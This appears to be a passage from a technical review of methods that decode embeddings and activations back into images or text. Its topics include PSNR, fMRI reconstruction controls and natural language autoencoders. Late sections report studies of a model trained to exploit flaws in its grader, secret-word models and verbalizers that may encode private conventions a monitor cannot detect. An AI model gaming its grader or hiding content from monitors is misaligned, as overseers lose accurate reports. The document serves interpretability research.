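Realistic detail also lowers PSNR. Suppose the embedding doesn't determine the ripples on the lake, so a pixel there has variance $v$ around its mean. A decoder that blurs the water outputs the mean, and its expected squared error is $v$. A decoder that draws realistic ripples at random adds its own variance, which raises the error to $2v$ and lowers PSNR by 3 dB, even though the lake looks far better. This can't explain the whole gap of almost 8 dB, particularly since SD-VAE's decoder was also trained to look realistic. The DINOv2 decoder evidently failed to recover a good deal of colour and texture.

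PSNR and rFID can even move in opposite directions. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, trained a decoder in a new way on unchanged DINOv3 features. PSNR improved from 27.04 to 27.52 dB, while rFID worsened from 0.18 to 0.42. PSNR and other paired measures are more informative than rFID about what an embedding encodes, because only they compare each decoded image with its original.

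### Adding earlier layers

Much of the detail missing from the last layer is easy to recover from earlier ones. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) summed each patch's vectors from the last $K$ of DINOv3's 24 layers, which gives a vector with the same number of dimensions as one from a single layer.

| Layers summed | PSNR | rFID | Linear probe on ImageNet |
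|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.44 dB | 0.53 | 85.3% |
| 4 | 20.50 dB | 0.44 | 85.2% |
| 8 | 23.30 dB | 0.26 | 85.1% |
| 23 | 27.03 dB | 0.18 | 85.2% |

Adding the earlier layers cut the squared error of the reconstructed pixels by more than 80% between the top and bottom rows, while the probe's accuracy at predicting categories hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in DINOv2. They kept the last layer's patch vectors and added eight vectors trained to collect information from chosen earlier layers. PSNR rose from 19.61 dB to 23.47 dB when the added vectors drew on the first four layers, but only to 20.72 dB when they drew on the last four. Retrieval with the added vectors tended to return pictures with similar colours, while retrieval with the patch vectors tended to return pictures with the same subject.

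A low PSNR from the last layer doesn't show that the layer has lost detail, because PSNR also depends on how the decoder was trained. By the data-processing inequality, the last layer can't contain more information about the picture than earlier layers, but it may contain just as much. Du and colleagues decoded a single intermediate layer of DINOv3 with two decoders. The one trained to decode the average of 23 layers reached only 14.31 dB, while the one trained on averages of randomly chosen layers reached 25.13 dB.

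How the decoder is trained also affects how important a layer appears to be. Leaving one early layer out of the average lowered PSNR by up to 3 dB with the ordinary decoder, but by less than 0.5 dB with the other decoder. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, training on more pictures raised PSNR for the 23-layer sum from 27.04 to 29.13 dB. PSNR therefore measures what one decoder recovered, and a better decoder may recover more.

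Training the encoder along with the decoder isn't a fair way to find that limit, because it changes the embeddings. When Wang and colleagues did so, PSNR rose to 33.83 dB, but that gives little evidence of what the original DINOv2 encoded.

### Recovering a picture from damaged features

A decoder isn't the only way back to pixels. The search that Onoo and colleagues used to recover pictures from noisy features is called feature inversion:

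$$\pi(h) = \arg\min_x \lVert f(x) - h \rVert^2 .$$

The search adjusts a picture 10,000 times to bring its features closer to $h$. To avoid speckled results, Onoo and colleagues generated the picture with a Deep Image Prior, an untrained network whose structure biases its output toward natural-looking images. Because the network is untrained, it can't add details learned from photographs.

In the lower layers of VGG19, the search still succeeded at a correlation distance of 0.7, where the added noise has about ten times the variance of the features. Onoo and colleagues call the largest distance that allows recovery the "representation size". They count a picture as recovered if its pixels are within a correlation distance of 0.1 of the original's.

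Such tolerance sounds remarkable, but a layer with many more numbers than the picture has colour values can tolerate a lot of noise through redundancy alone. If a layer simply repeated every colour value 21 times with independent noise, averaging the copies would reduce the noise variance 21-fold. Onoo and colleagues also measured how much noise the Deep Image Prior could remove from the raw pixels without any encoder. Combining that figure with VGG19's standard layer sizes gives a rough estimate of what repetition alone would achieve:

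| Features | Numbers per colour value | Measured size | Expected from repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 1 | 0.32 | – |
| First layer of block 1 | 21 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| First layer of block 2 | 11 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| First layer of block 3 | 5.3 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| First layer of block 4 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| First layer of block 5 | 0.67 | 0.11 | – |

Redundancy can explain most of the tolerance in the early layers. This agrees with Onoo and colleagues' explanation, which they illustrate with 100 simulated neurons that respond to a single number. In block 4, the measured size is below the estimate, which suggests that fine detail there is either partly lost or harder to recover by this search.

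Feature inversion also has limitations. Pictures of random noise had a representation size of zero in every layer of VGG19. The Deep Image Prior does not easily produce noise, so the zero may be due more to the search than to the encoder. With CLIP, the search was unstable and often returned a picture of a single colour.

### Should recoverability define representation?

Onoo and colleagues define what features represent only by what a readout recovers from them, not by what caused them. Their main argument for this definition is that it can account for mistakes. Suppose somebody sees a rope and reports a snake. If brain activity represents whatever caused it, hers represents a rope, and it is hard to say what went wrong. Under their definition, with her report as the readout, the activity represents a snake and so misrepresents the scene, which contains a rope. The definition also covers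 dreams, in which a person may report a dog although no dog or picture of one caused the activity.

The definition is too permissive because it allows any readout. With feature inversion as the readout, the raw pixels of the swan photograph represent everything in it, which is the same problem as decoding from the retina. Requiring robustness to noise doesn't help much. By the estimate above, a device that copied every colour value 21 times would have about the same representation size as VGG19's first layer, without doing anything towards recognising a swan.

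The search might recover information that the network itself doesn't use, because the search can run the encoder thousands of times, while the network's next layer receives the features once. Passing the noisy features through the rest of VGG19 would be one way to test this. If the predicted class changed while the picture was still recoverable, the network would be failing to use information that the search could find.

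The definition is therefore most useful when the readout suits the question. Feature inversion can help show whether information is present, but the readout should be the network's own later layers if the question is what the network itself represents the picture as showing.

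## Testing whether a reconstruction comes from the embedding or from the decoder

A search with an untrained network adds little to a picture beyond smoothness, but a diffusion model trained on millions of photographs can add a lot of detail. It can turn an embedding that records only "swan on water" into a sharp picture of a swan with wet feathers and reeds on the far bank. A viewer can't tell which of these details were in the embedding and which came from the decoder prior (what the decoder would produce from its training regardless of what the embedding contains).

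Even a well-built decoder can add false details. If a swan facing left and a swan facing right have the same embedding, a decoder that always returns one sharp swan is wrong about one of them. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling et al., 2026) develops this into a theory for measurements such as MRI scans. Different realistic pictures could have produced the same measurement, allowing for noise. If a decoder's output is realistic and fits the measurement, its false details can be no larger than the largest difference between any two of those pictures. This limit depends on the measurement, not the decoder. A stored embedding has almost no noise, so even tiny differences between embeddings can carry information, but only a sufficiently sensitive decoder can use it.

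The problem is especially clear in attempts to reconstruct what people see from brain scans. Functional MRI (fMRI) records activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels, which gives a vector for each picture a person looks at. The same tests apply to a vector from a self-supervised encoder.

### Convincing pictures from shuffled scans

Most reconstruction methods have two parts. A translator, often a linear regression, uses the scan to predict the features an image network would compute for the picture. A generator then turns the predicted features into an image.

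*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods. StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser predict CLIP and other features and pass them to diffusion models. The older iCNN predicts the features of several VGG19 layers and searches for an image whose features match them.

On the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each viewed thousands of photographs, Brain-Diffuser reproduced most of the layout and subject matter. Shirakawa and colleagues then used Deeprecon, whose test set contains artificial images and photographs from categories absent from the training set. Both diffusion methods did much worse there, producing realistic scenes even when the person had looked at a simple geometric shape. iCNN's pictures resembled the originals on both datasets.

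The comparison has two weaknesses. One of the researchers, Kamitani, helped develop both iCNN and Deeprecon. Deeprecon also has only about 8,000 scans per person, compared with 30,000 in the Natural Scenes Dataset. This difference may explain part of the decline, although iCNN still worked with the smaller number.

The caption CLIP features for photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset form only about 40 clusters, each describable by a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis". The test photographs fall into the same clusters as the training photographs, and many closely match training photographs even in layout. A translator can therefore do well by identifying a photograph's cluster.

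The StableDiffusionReconstruction evaluation generated five images per test picture and kept the one most similar to the original. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this after shuffling each voxel's values across the test pictures, which removes the link between a scan and its picture. The best of five could still look like a successful reconstruction. They show examples but don't report how often this happened.

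### Output dimension collapse

Shirakawa and colleagues attribute much of this to output dimension collapse. A translator trained on too few kinds of picture can produce only features that resemble those kinds. With ridge regression, the predicted features for a new scan are always a weighted sum of the training pictures' features,

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, y_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is the feature vector of training picture $i$. The new scan affects only the weights $m_i$.

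Suppose the training pictures show only swans, with features $(1,0,0)$, and boats, with features $(0,1,0)$. Every weighted sum of these vectors has a zero in the third coordinate. If the person looks at a teapot, with features $(0,0,1)$, the translator can't produce that vector, however clearly the scan distinguishes teapots from other things. The generator instead receives some mixture of swan and boat features and turns it into a realistic picture.

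Real swans differ from one another, so the third coordinate would vary a little in training. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) note that the sum strictly limits the output only when there are fewer training pictures than feature dimensions. With more pictures, the regression's penalty still pulls predictions towards the directions in which the training features vary most.

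Shirakawa and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulation. They generated clustered feature vectors, turned them into artificial brain data with a linear map plus noise, and trained a ridge regression on 500,000 examples. They tested it on a cluster left out of the training data. When the training data had few clusters, the predictions never identified the new cluster, although they always identified clusters from the training data. When it had enough clusters, the new one was as easy to identify as the others. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions.

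Varied examples helped where a huge number of similar ones had not. But the simulation is a favourable case, because linear regression is well suited to undoing a linear map. Real scans and embeddings may require more variety or a different kind of translator.

To look for collapse, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the effective number of dimensions in the predicted and true features,

$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_j v_j\right)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2},$$

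where $v_j$ is the variance along principal component $j$. Four equal variances give $r = 4$, while variances of 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.4. A much lower value for the predictions means that they have lost variety. The cause may be collapse, but it may also be that the scan lacks the information, since a good regression also shrinks whatever it cannot predict.

The same can happen when a researcher trains a translator to connect a self-supervised encoder to an existing image generator. If she trains it on 40 kinds of photograph and it fails on another kind, the failure is weak evidence about the encoder.

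### How much a success counts as evidence

In July 2026, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, set out how to calculate what a successful reconstruction is worth. The evidence is the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{the content came from the signal})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{it did not})}.$$

Multiplying the prior odds by $\Lambda$ gives the odds after seeing the success. The first two rows below use Kamitani and Shirakawa's illustrative figures, and the other rows extend their example. "Content" here means detail beyond the picture's category.

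| What counts as success | If the content came from the signal | If it did not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture looks realistic | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| It identifies the target among 100 well-matched candidates | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 |
| The same, but only ten candidates share the target's category | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| The same, but no other candidate shares its category | about 1 | 1 | about 1 |
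| The best of 20 samples identifies the target among 100 well-matched candidates | at most 1 | 0.18 | at most 5.5 |

Suppose a researcher starts with a 10% estimate of the chance that the details came from the signal. A realistic picture raises this estimate to only 10.5%, while identifying the target among 100 well-matched candidates raises it to 91%.

The third and fourth rows assume that the signal reveals only the category. If ten candidates share the category, the decoder picks the right one a tenth of the time by chance. If only the target belongs to it, the decoder always succeeds, so its success is not evidence that the signal contains details beyond the category.

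The last row follows from the chance that at least one of $m$ independent samples succeeds,

$$1 - (1 - \gamma)^m,$$

where $\gamma$ is the chance for one sample without any help from the signal. With $\gamma = 0.01$, this is 4.9% for five samples, 18% for 20 and 50% for 69. Whoever picks the best sample by comparing it with the original is also using the answer to produce the result.

Pairwise identification, which offers the target and only one distractor, is common in this field and especially easy to pass. If the test set has $k$ equally large categories and the decoder recovers only the category, its expected accuracy is

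$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) q .$$

A distractor shares the target's category with probability $1/k$, and the decoder is then right half the time by chance. Otherwise it is right with probability $q$. If $q = 1$, accuracy is 75% with two categories, 95% with ten and almost 99% with 40. *NeuroPictor* (2024), another method tested on the Natural Scenes Dataset, scored 94.5% and 93.3% on two measures of this kind based on high-level image features. A decoder that recovered only the category could in principle match these scores.

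Higher resolution doesn't make a reconstruction stronger evidence. If a decoder without any signal would pass a test one time in 50, passing is about as strong evidence as picking correctly from 50 options. A viewer who imagines a million possible pictures overestimates the evidence by a factor of 20,000. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the logarithm of this factor phantom evidence.

A large gallery of successful reconstructions provides less evidence than its size suggests, because the same generator produced all the pictures. In a simple model where every pair of results has correlation $\rho$, $n$ results provide as much evidence as $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, 100 results are equivalent to about nine independent ones.

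### Finding the floor with null embeddings

The first check is to run the decoder without the signal. Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BrainBits*, replaced the brain data with random numbers, trained the translator on them, and scored the resulting pictures. This gives a floor for each measure. They also gave the generator the true features of each picture, which gives a ceiling. These are the approximate values for Brain-Diffuser:

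| Measure | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim, a measure of perceptual similarity | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Similarity of CLIP features | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| SSIM, a measure of similar local structure | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 |

An SSIM of 0.25 is two-thirds of the way from its floor to its ceiling, while a CLIP similarity of 0.60 is less than a third of the way, despite being the higher number.

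Random numbers are a crude control for an already trained decoder, because they resemble no real embedding and the pictures may be poor for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the decoder the embedding of a different picture, with the same random seeds, and measuring how far the score falls. They suggest doing this once with a picture from anywhere in the test set and once with one from the same category as the original.

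Suppose reconstructions of the swan photograph score 0.80 from its own embedding, 0.74 from other swans' embeddings and 0.50 from embeddings of unrelated pictures. The category accounts for 0.24 of the 0.30 drop, and what distinguishes this swan photograph from others accounts for only 0.06. Even that 0.06 might reflect only overall brightness. Zhang and colleagues describe their measure as a diagnostic that nobody has yet validated on independent data.

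They also compile human judgements based on a similar control. Raters compared the reconstruction from the right scan with one that the same method had produced from a different scan, so both had the benefit of the same generator. For pictures that the participants had seen, the raters chose correctly this often, with 50% expected from guessing:

| Method | Simple shapes | Complex scenes |
|---|---|---|
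| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8% | 88.5% |
| iCNN | 75.9% | 73.2% |
| StableDiffusionReconstruction | 49.0% | 50.2% |

Brain-Diffuser clearly used the scans, though its lead over iCNN disappeared on simple shapes. This fits Shirakawa and colleagues' finding that Brain-Diffuser depends on familiar kinds of picture. The distractors did not have to share the target's category, so the 88.5% score may largely reflect getting the category right. StableDiffusionReconstruction did no better than chance.

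A control should include every step of the original procedure. If the researcher normally generates five samples and keeps the best, she should do the same with the null embeddings, or the baseline score will be too low. *Neurons++* (2026) uses a more selective test that perturbs the scan or removes the signal from particular brain regions. If the picture changes, the output depends on that part of the input, but the picture's details may still be wrong.

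Mayo and colleagues also measured how much of the scan the methods needed. When they compressed about 14,000 voxels into 50 numbers, Brain-Diffuser kept 75% of its original DreamSim score, 95% of its CLIP score and 89% of its pixel correlation. About 16 dimensions accounted for nearly all the variance in those 50 numbers. This suggests that the generator supplies much of the detail, but doesn't prove it, because the compression was trained to make the 50 numbers as useful as possible. If the percentages are ratios of raw scores, they also include the score the generator would get from noise.

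### Finding the generator's ceiling

The recovery check gives the generator the true features of the target picture instead of predicted ones. If the generator can't reproduce the picture from these, its reconstructions wouldn't be faithful even with a perfect translator.

When Shirakawa and colleagues did this, both diffusion methods returned pictures with similar subjects but different appearances, while iCNN returned close matches. In Brain-Diffuser, the features used for the rough first image recovered the original well, but the CLIP features did not. Its final pictures are therefore weak evidence of whether the scan contained the exact shape or position of an object.

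The generator's own training can also make recovery look better. Shirakawa and colleagues reconstructed pictures from single layers of VGG19. The results were reasonably good up to about the 11th layer when they adjusted pixels directly, the 13th with a Deep Image Prior, and the 15th with a generator trained on natural images. Some of the detail recovered from the deepest layers may come from the generator's training. The check is therefore worth repeating on unusual pictures, such as artificial shapes, where knowledge of ordinary photographs helps less.

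This check separates the translator's errors from the generator's. A decoder such as RCDM receives the embedding directly, without a translator, so its ordinary reconstructions already serve as the recovery check. For such a decoder, the researcher needs another comparison, such as the same type of decoder trained on an earlier layer.

### Hard candidates and missing categories

A test for details needs distractors that share everything except those details. For the swan photograph, these might be 99 other photographs of single swans on water, with similar colours and brightness. Near-duplicates make the test too hard because even a good decoder will confuse them, which lowers the numerator of the likelihood ratio as well as the denominator.

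In a very hard test, Shirakawa and colleagues compared each prediction with the true features of the test picture and all 8,859 training pictures. Predicted CLIP features identified the test picture almost 0% of the time, while predicted features from VGG19's intermediate layers did so moderately often. The test favours the training pictures because each prediction is a weighted sum of their features, but the VGG19 result shows that a translator can still identify the test picture.

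The measure of similarity should be independent of the decoder. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a reanalysis of reconstructions made from predicted CLIP features. Pairwise accuracy was about 75% when measured with CLIP features but close to chance when measured by pixel correlation. RCDM's re-encoding check has a similar limitation because it compares pictures using the same encoder that produced the embedding.

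Holding out whole categories tests whether the translator can generalize beyond the kinds of pictures it was trained on. Shirakawa and colleagues divided the Natural Scenes Dataset into 40 clusters and removed one at a time from the training data. When they tested pictures from the missing cluster, such as skiing, the predicted CLIP features often identified the right cluster with 0% accuracy. Accuracy was much higher when they trained on the same number of pictures drawn from all the clusters.

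Pairwise accuracy on the same held-out pictures was still often above chance. For example, a prediction for a skiing picture might land among other outdoor sports, closer to skiing than to a kitchen. The scans therefore contained some relevant information even when the translator could not produce the correct category. Failure on a held-out category is evidence that the readout generalises poorly, but the signal may still contain the category.

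### Comparing with the nearest training picture

The last check is whether the decoder does better than returning a picture from its training set. In *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for networks that infer an object's three-dimensional shape from one photograph. Their baseline used the photograph to retrieve the most suitable shape from the training set. On average, the retrieved shape overlapped with the true shape better than the output of any of the three reconstruction networks they tested, and the baseline had the best results in 30 of 55 object classes. They concluded that the networks mostly recognised objects and did little reconstruction.

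They also found the training shape closest to each true shape, which is the best any retrieval method could do. These shapes scored far higher than the outputs of all the other methods, so the training set contained better answers than any of those methods had produced.

However, reconstruction can outperform retrieval. In *Detail Preserved Point Cloud Completion via Separated Feature Aggregation* (2020), networks that completed partly scanned objects had average scores of 0.62 and 0.65, against 0.44 for retrieval. A partial scan gives the positions of many points on the object, so the network may have less to fill in.

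Nearest-neighbour retrieval might do well on the Natural Scenes Dataset, because many test photographs have close matches in the training set. A researcher who tests a reconstruction method there should therefore compare it with retrieval from the same scans.

Retrieval avoids the serious failure of inventing details and presenting them as part of the original, because it returns an existing picture whose source anyone can check. People can still misread the picture's details. In Tatarchenko and colleagues' study, the retrieved shapes often looked better than the networks' output but were not necessarily correct.

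Retrieval still has the other failures. It can only return what its reference set contains, which is an even stricter limit than output dimension collapse. It can pass an easy identification test by matching the category, and near-duplicates of test pictures in the reference set inflate its score. Choosing whichever of several neighbours best matches the original has the same effect as choosing the best of several samples. Retrieval also returns a realistic picture for a shuffled embedding, unless the researcher rejects matches that are too distant.

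## Decoding activations into text

A decoder that generates text can invent details as easily as one that generates images. Researchers have mostly built text decoders for language models, which represent each token (a word or word fragment) with vectors called activations. A verbalizer is a second language model that receives activations from the model under study, called the target model, and writes text about them. It can write any sentence, whereas LatentLens can only return phrases from its reference set.

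### Verbalizers trained on known answers

The simplest verbalizer, Patchscopes, needs no training. It inserts an activation from the target model into a prompt for an ordinary language model, often a copy of the target, and that model then continues the text.

Training usually makes verbalizers more accurate. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers to answer questions about activations. The prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question such as whether the text is positive. After the second layer, they add the activation $v$ to the placeholder's own vector $h$, scaled to the same length:

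$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The roughly one million training examples all have known answers. Some are questions about hidden instructions that the target model received before a conversation, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, or requests for up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the verbalizer on models that other researchers had trained to help a user guess a secret word without stating it. The word was not in the input, and the verbalizer had not been trained on activations from such models. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It also often gave wrong answers, because it had not been trained to express uncertainty.

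Researchers can train this kind of verbalizer only on questions whose answers they know. The verbalizer may also repeat an answer suggested by the question instead of decoding one from the activation.

### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers at Anthropic published a design in May 2026 that needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. The activation verbalizer (AV) turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor (AR) sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The loss is the average squared error,

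$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)} \lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2 .$$

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the unexplained variance used for encoding probes:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h} \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

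Training has two stages:

1. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, reads snippets of text and lists what a model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
2. In reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes descriptions and receives a higher reward the more accurately the reconstructor rebuilds the activation. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its warm-start style. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

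The loss doesn't require readable text. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though FVE rose.

The method is useful for finding hypotheses that nobody had thought to test. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

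### Accurate vectors from false sentences

A high FVE doesn't show that the verbalizer's sentences are true, although Anthropic introduced the method as one that "does speak for itself". If the verbalizer wrote "goose" for every swan and "swan" for every goose, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back, the loss would be the same as for correct descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that no reconstruction score can distinguish between two such conventions, although people reading the text would draw different conclusions.

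Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't depend much on exact wording or order. But this test would not detect the swap, because a paraphrase or translation of "goose" still means goose.

A second reconstructor, trained separately, could detect such a private convention. Dingeto (2026) tested this in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, using small autoencoders trained on artificial texts with known content. In all five runs with standard training, the original reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. It depended on 53% to 89% of the claims in the affected parts of the descriptions, while the independent reconstructor depended on only 8% to 23%. Both still depended on true claims. Denamganaï made a similar comparison for two publicly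 released autoencoders and found signs of a private convention in the one for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

False claims can also remain in a description because they make little difference to the reconstruction. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a released Qwen autoencoder, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction, although the overall score was 0.84, where 0 is chance. The true share is probably higher, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Linear probes recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general topic, so many of the details may not have been in the activation.

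The warm start affects how many claims are true. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an autoencoder started from deliberately implausible descriptions. It reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a standard one but produced about a tenth as many plausible claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another Claude model check claims about the input text in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations. They call the false claims confabulations. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

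They also found two weak signs that a claim is true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, though the difference was noisy. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. All this evidence concerns claims about the input, which anyone can check, so it doesn't establish how often claims about the model's reasoning are true.

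Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) reported in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that they had reduced false claims about the input by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

Denamganaï tested whether descriptions with such errors still help a reader. Like many reconstructions from brain scans, the descriptions convey the general subject far better than the details. Automated readers could usually use them to tell which conversation an activation came from, but did much worse when they had to choose between a true account of the conversation and versions with one or two details changed. On this harder test, a language model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, where 0% is the score of a reader given shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. It scored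 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself.

### Steering with edited explanations

Editing a description makes it possible to test whether its content affects what the target model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a rhyming second line, which it normally ended with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

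$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}}).$$

Finally, they added this direction to the model's activation at that one position,

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning of rhymes.

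This shows that the reconstructor can turn edited words into a direction that changes the output. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true, because the new direction might promote the word "mouse" whatever the model had planned.

A second experiment avoids part of this problem. When Opus 4.6 received instructions with a formula that rewarded even numbers, and then a request for an odd number, it nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than adding a random direction did, although the edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number. The behaviour was fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

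They conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the added direction may work like a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The activation could then represent a belief, the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer, and steering would have the same effect in each case. This objection seems right. Making the same edit in a description of an unrelated activation would be a useful further control. If the resulting direction steered the model just as well, successful steering would show little about what the verbalizer had found in the original activation.

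### The privileged-information test

A verbalizer's answer may be correct without revealing anything about the target model beyond its input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if researchers can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested Patchscopes and LIT, a supervised verbalizer trained on questions about hidden instructions, on six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the input text and the question, but no activations. These are the average accuracies:

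| Readout | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LIT did significantly better than the baseline on two of the six sets with Llama 3, but not on average. LIT could find out which country a question was about only from the activations, but it could then have supplied the currency from its own knowledge. These questions therefore can't show whether the target model had already retrieved the currency.

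Li and colleagues showed that this route is possible. They trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama 3's activations at a single layer, then had an ordinary Llama 3 answer from the reconstructed text. The average accuracy of this method was also 0.64.

Li and colleagues next trained a target model, but not the verbalizer, on biographies of invented people with invented favourite foods, sports and so on. The target learned these facts, but LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six kinds of question. They then did the reverse, training the verbalizer on invented people who were absent from the target's training data. A faithful readout should have scored zero, but LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. Some correct answers may have been guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the target hadn't learned those values either. The verbalizer's knowledge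 thus plays the same role as the decoder prior does for images.

The zero scores are weaker evidence than these false successes. In a related experiment, a linear probe on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, so the invented facts may have been hard for any method to read. More varied training also seems to help. Karvonen and colleagues built a similar test from fictional people with randomly assigned attributes. Their verbalizers had not been trained on these facts, but answered about 14% of questions correctly for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained verbalizer answered about 5% correctly for the open models.

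### What this implies for autoencoders

Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes and LIT, not natural language autoencoders, so their scores don't show how well autoencoder training works. Such training might reduce the problem, because a fact not reflected in the activation doesn't help to reconstruct it. But a false addition may barely worsen the reconstruction, as Dingeto found, so training might only weakly discourage it.

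The loss also does not favour privileged information. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's early layers, so it could produce a very accurate activation from a description that repeated the input text. The length limit prevents this for long inputs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that quoted the input word for word.

The criticism of the benchmarks does apply to autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on the five tasks they used to track training. A comparison with a text-only baseline is therefore just as necessary here, and later studies have made one.

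Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B judge a blog author's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways they asked, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions therefore conveyed information that the model could not readily report. That information was still in the text, and Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, inferred all three attributes from the text much more accurately.

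Recovering a secret that exists only in the target's weights is a stricter test. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied an autoencoder to the difference between a secret-word model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models they tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. Automated investigators using an autoencoder discovered this without access to the training data. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the same model, so its descriptions may have come from its own knowledge of the flaws. In that case, they would still reveal something the target model had learned, but not necessarily what it was representing at that moment.

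In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reported a negative result on ordinary behaviour. They collected surprising answers from language models and measured which changes to the prompt altered them. For example, one model misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after they renamed two variables. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effects of such changes. Neither autoencoder descriptions nor activation oracles improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The autoencoder descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

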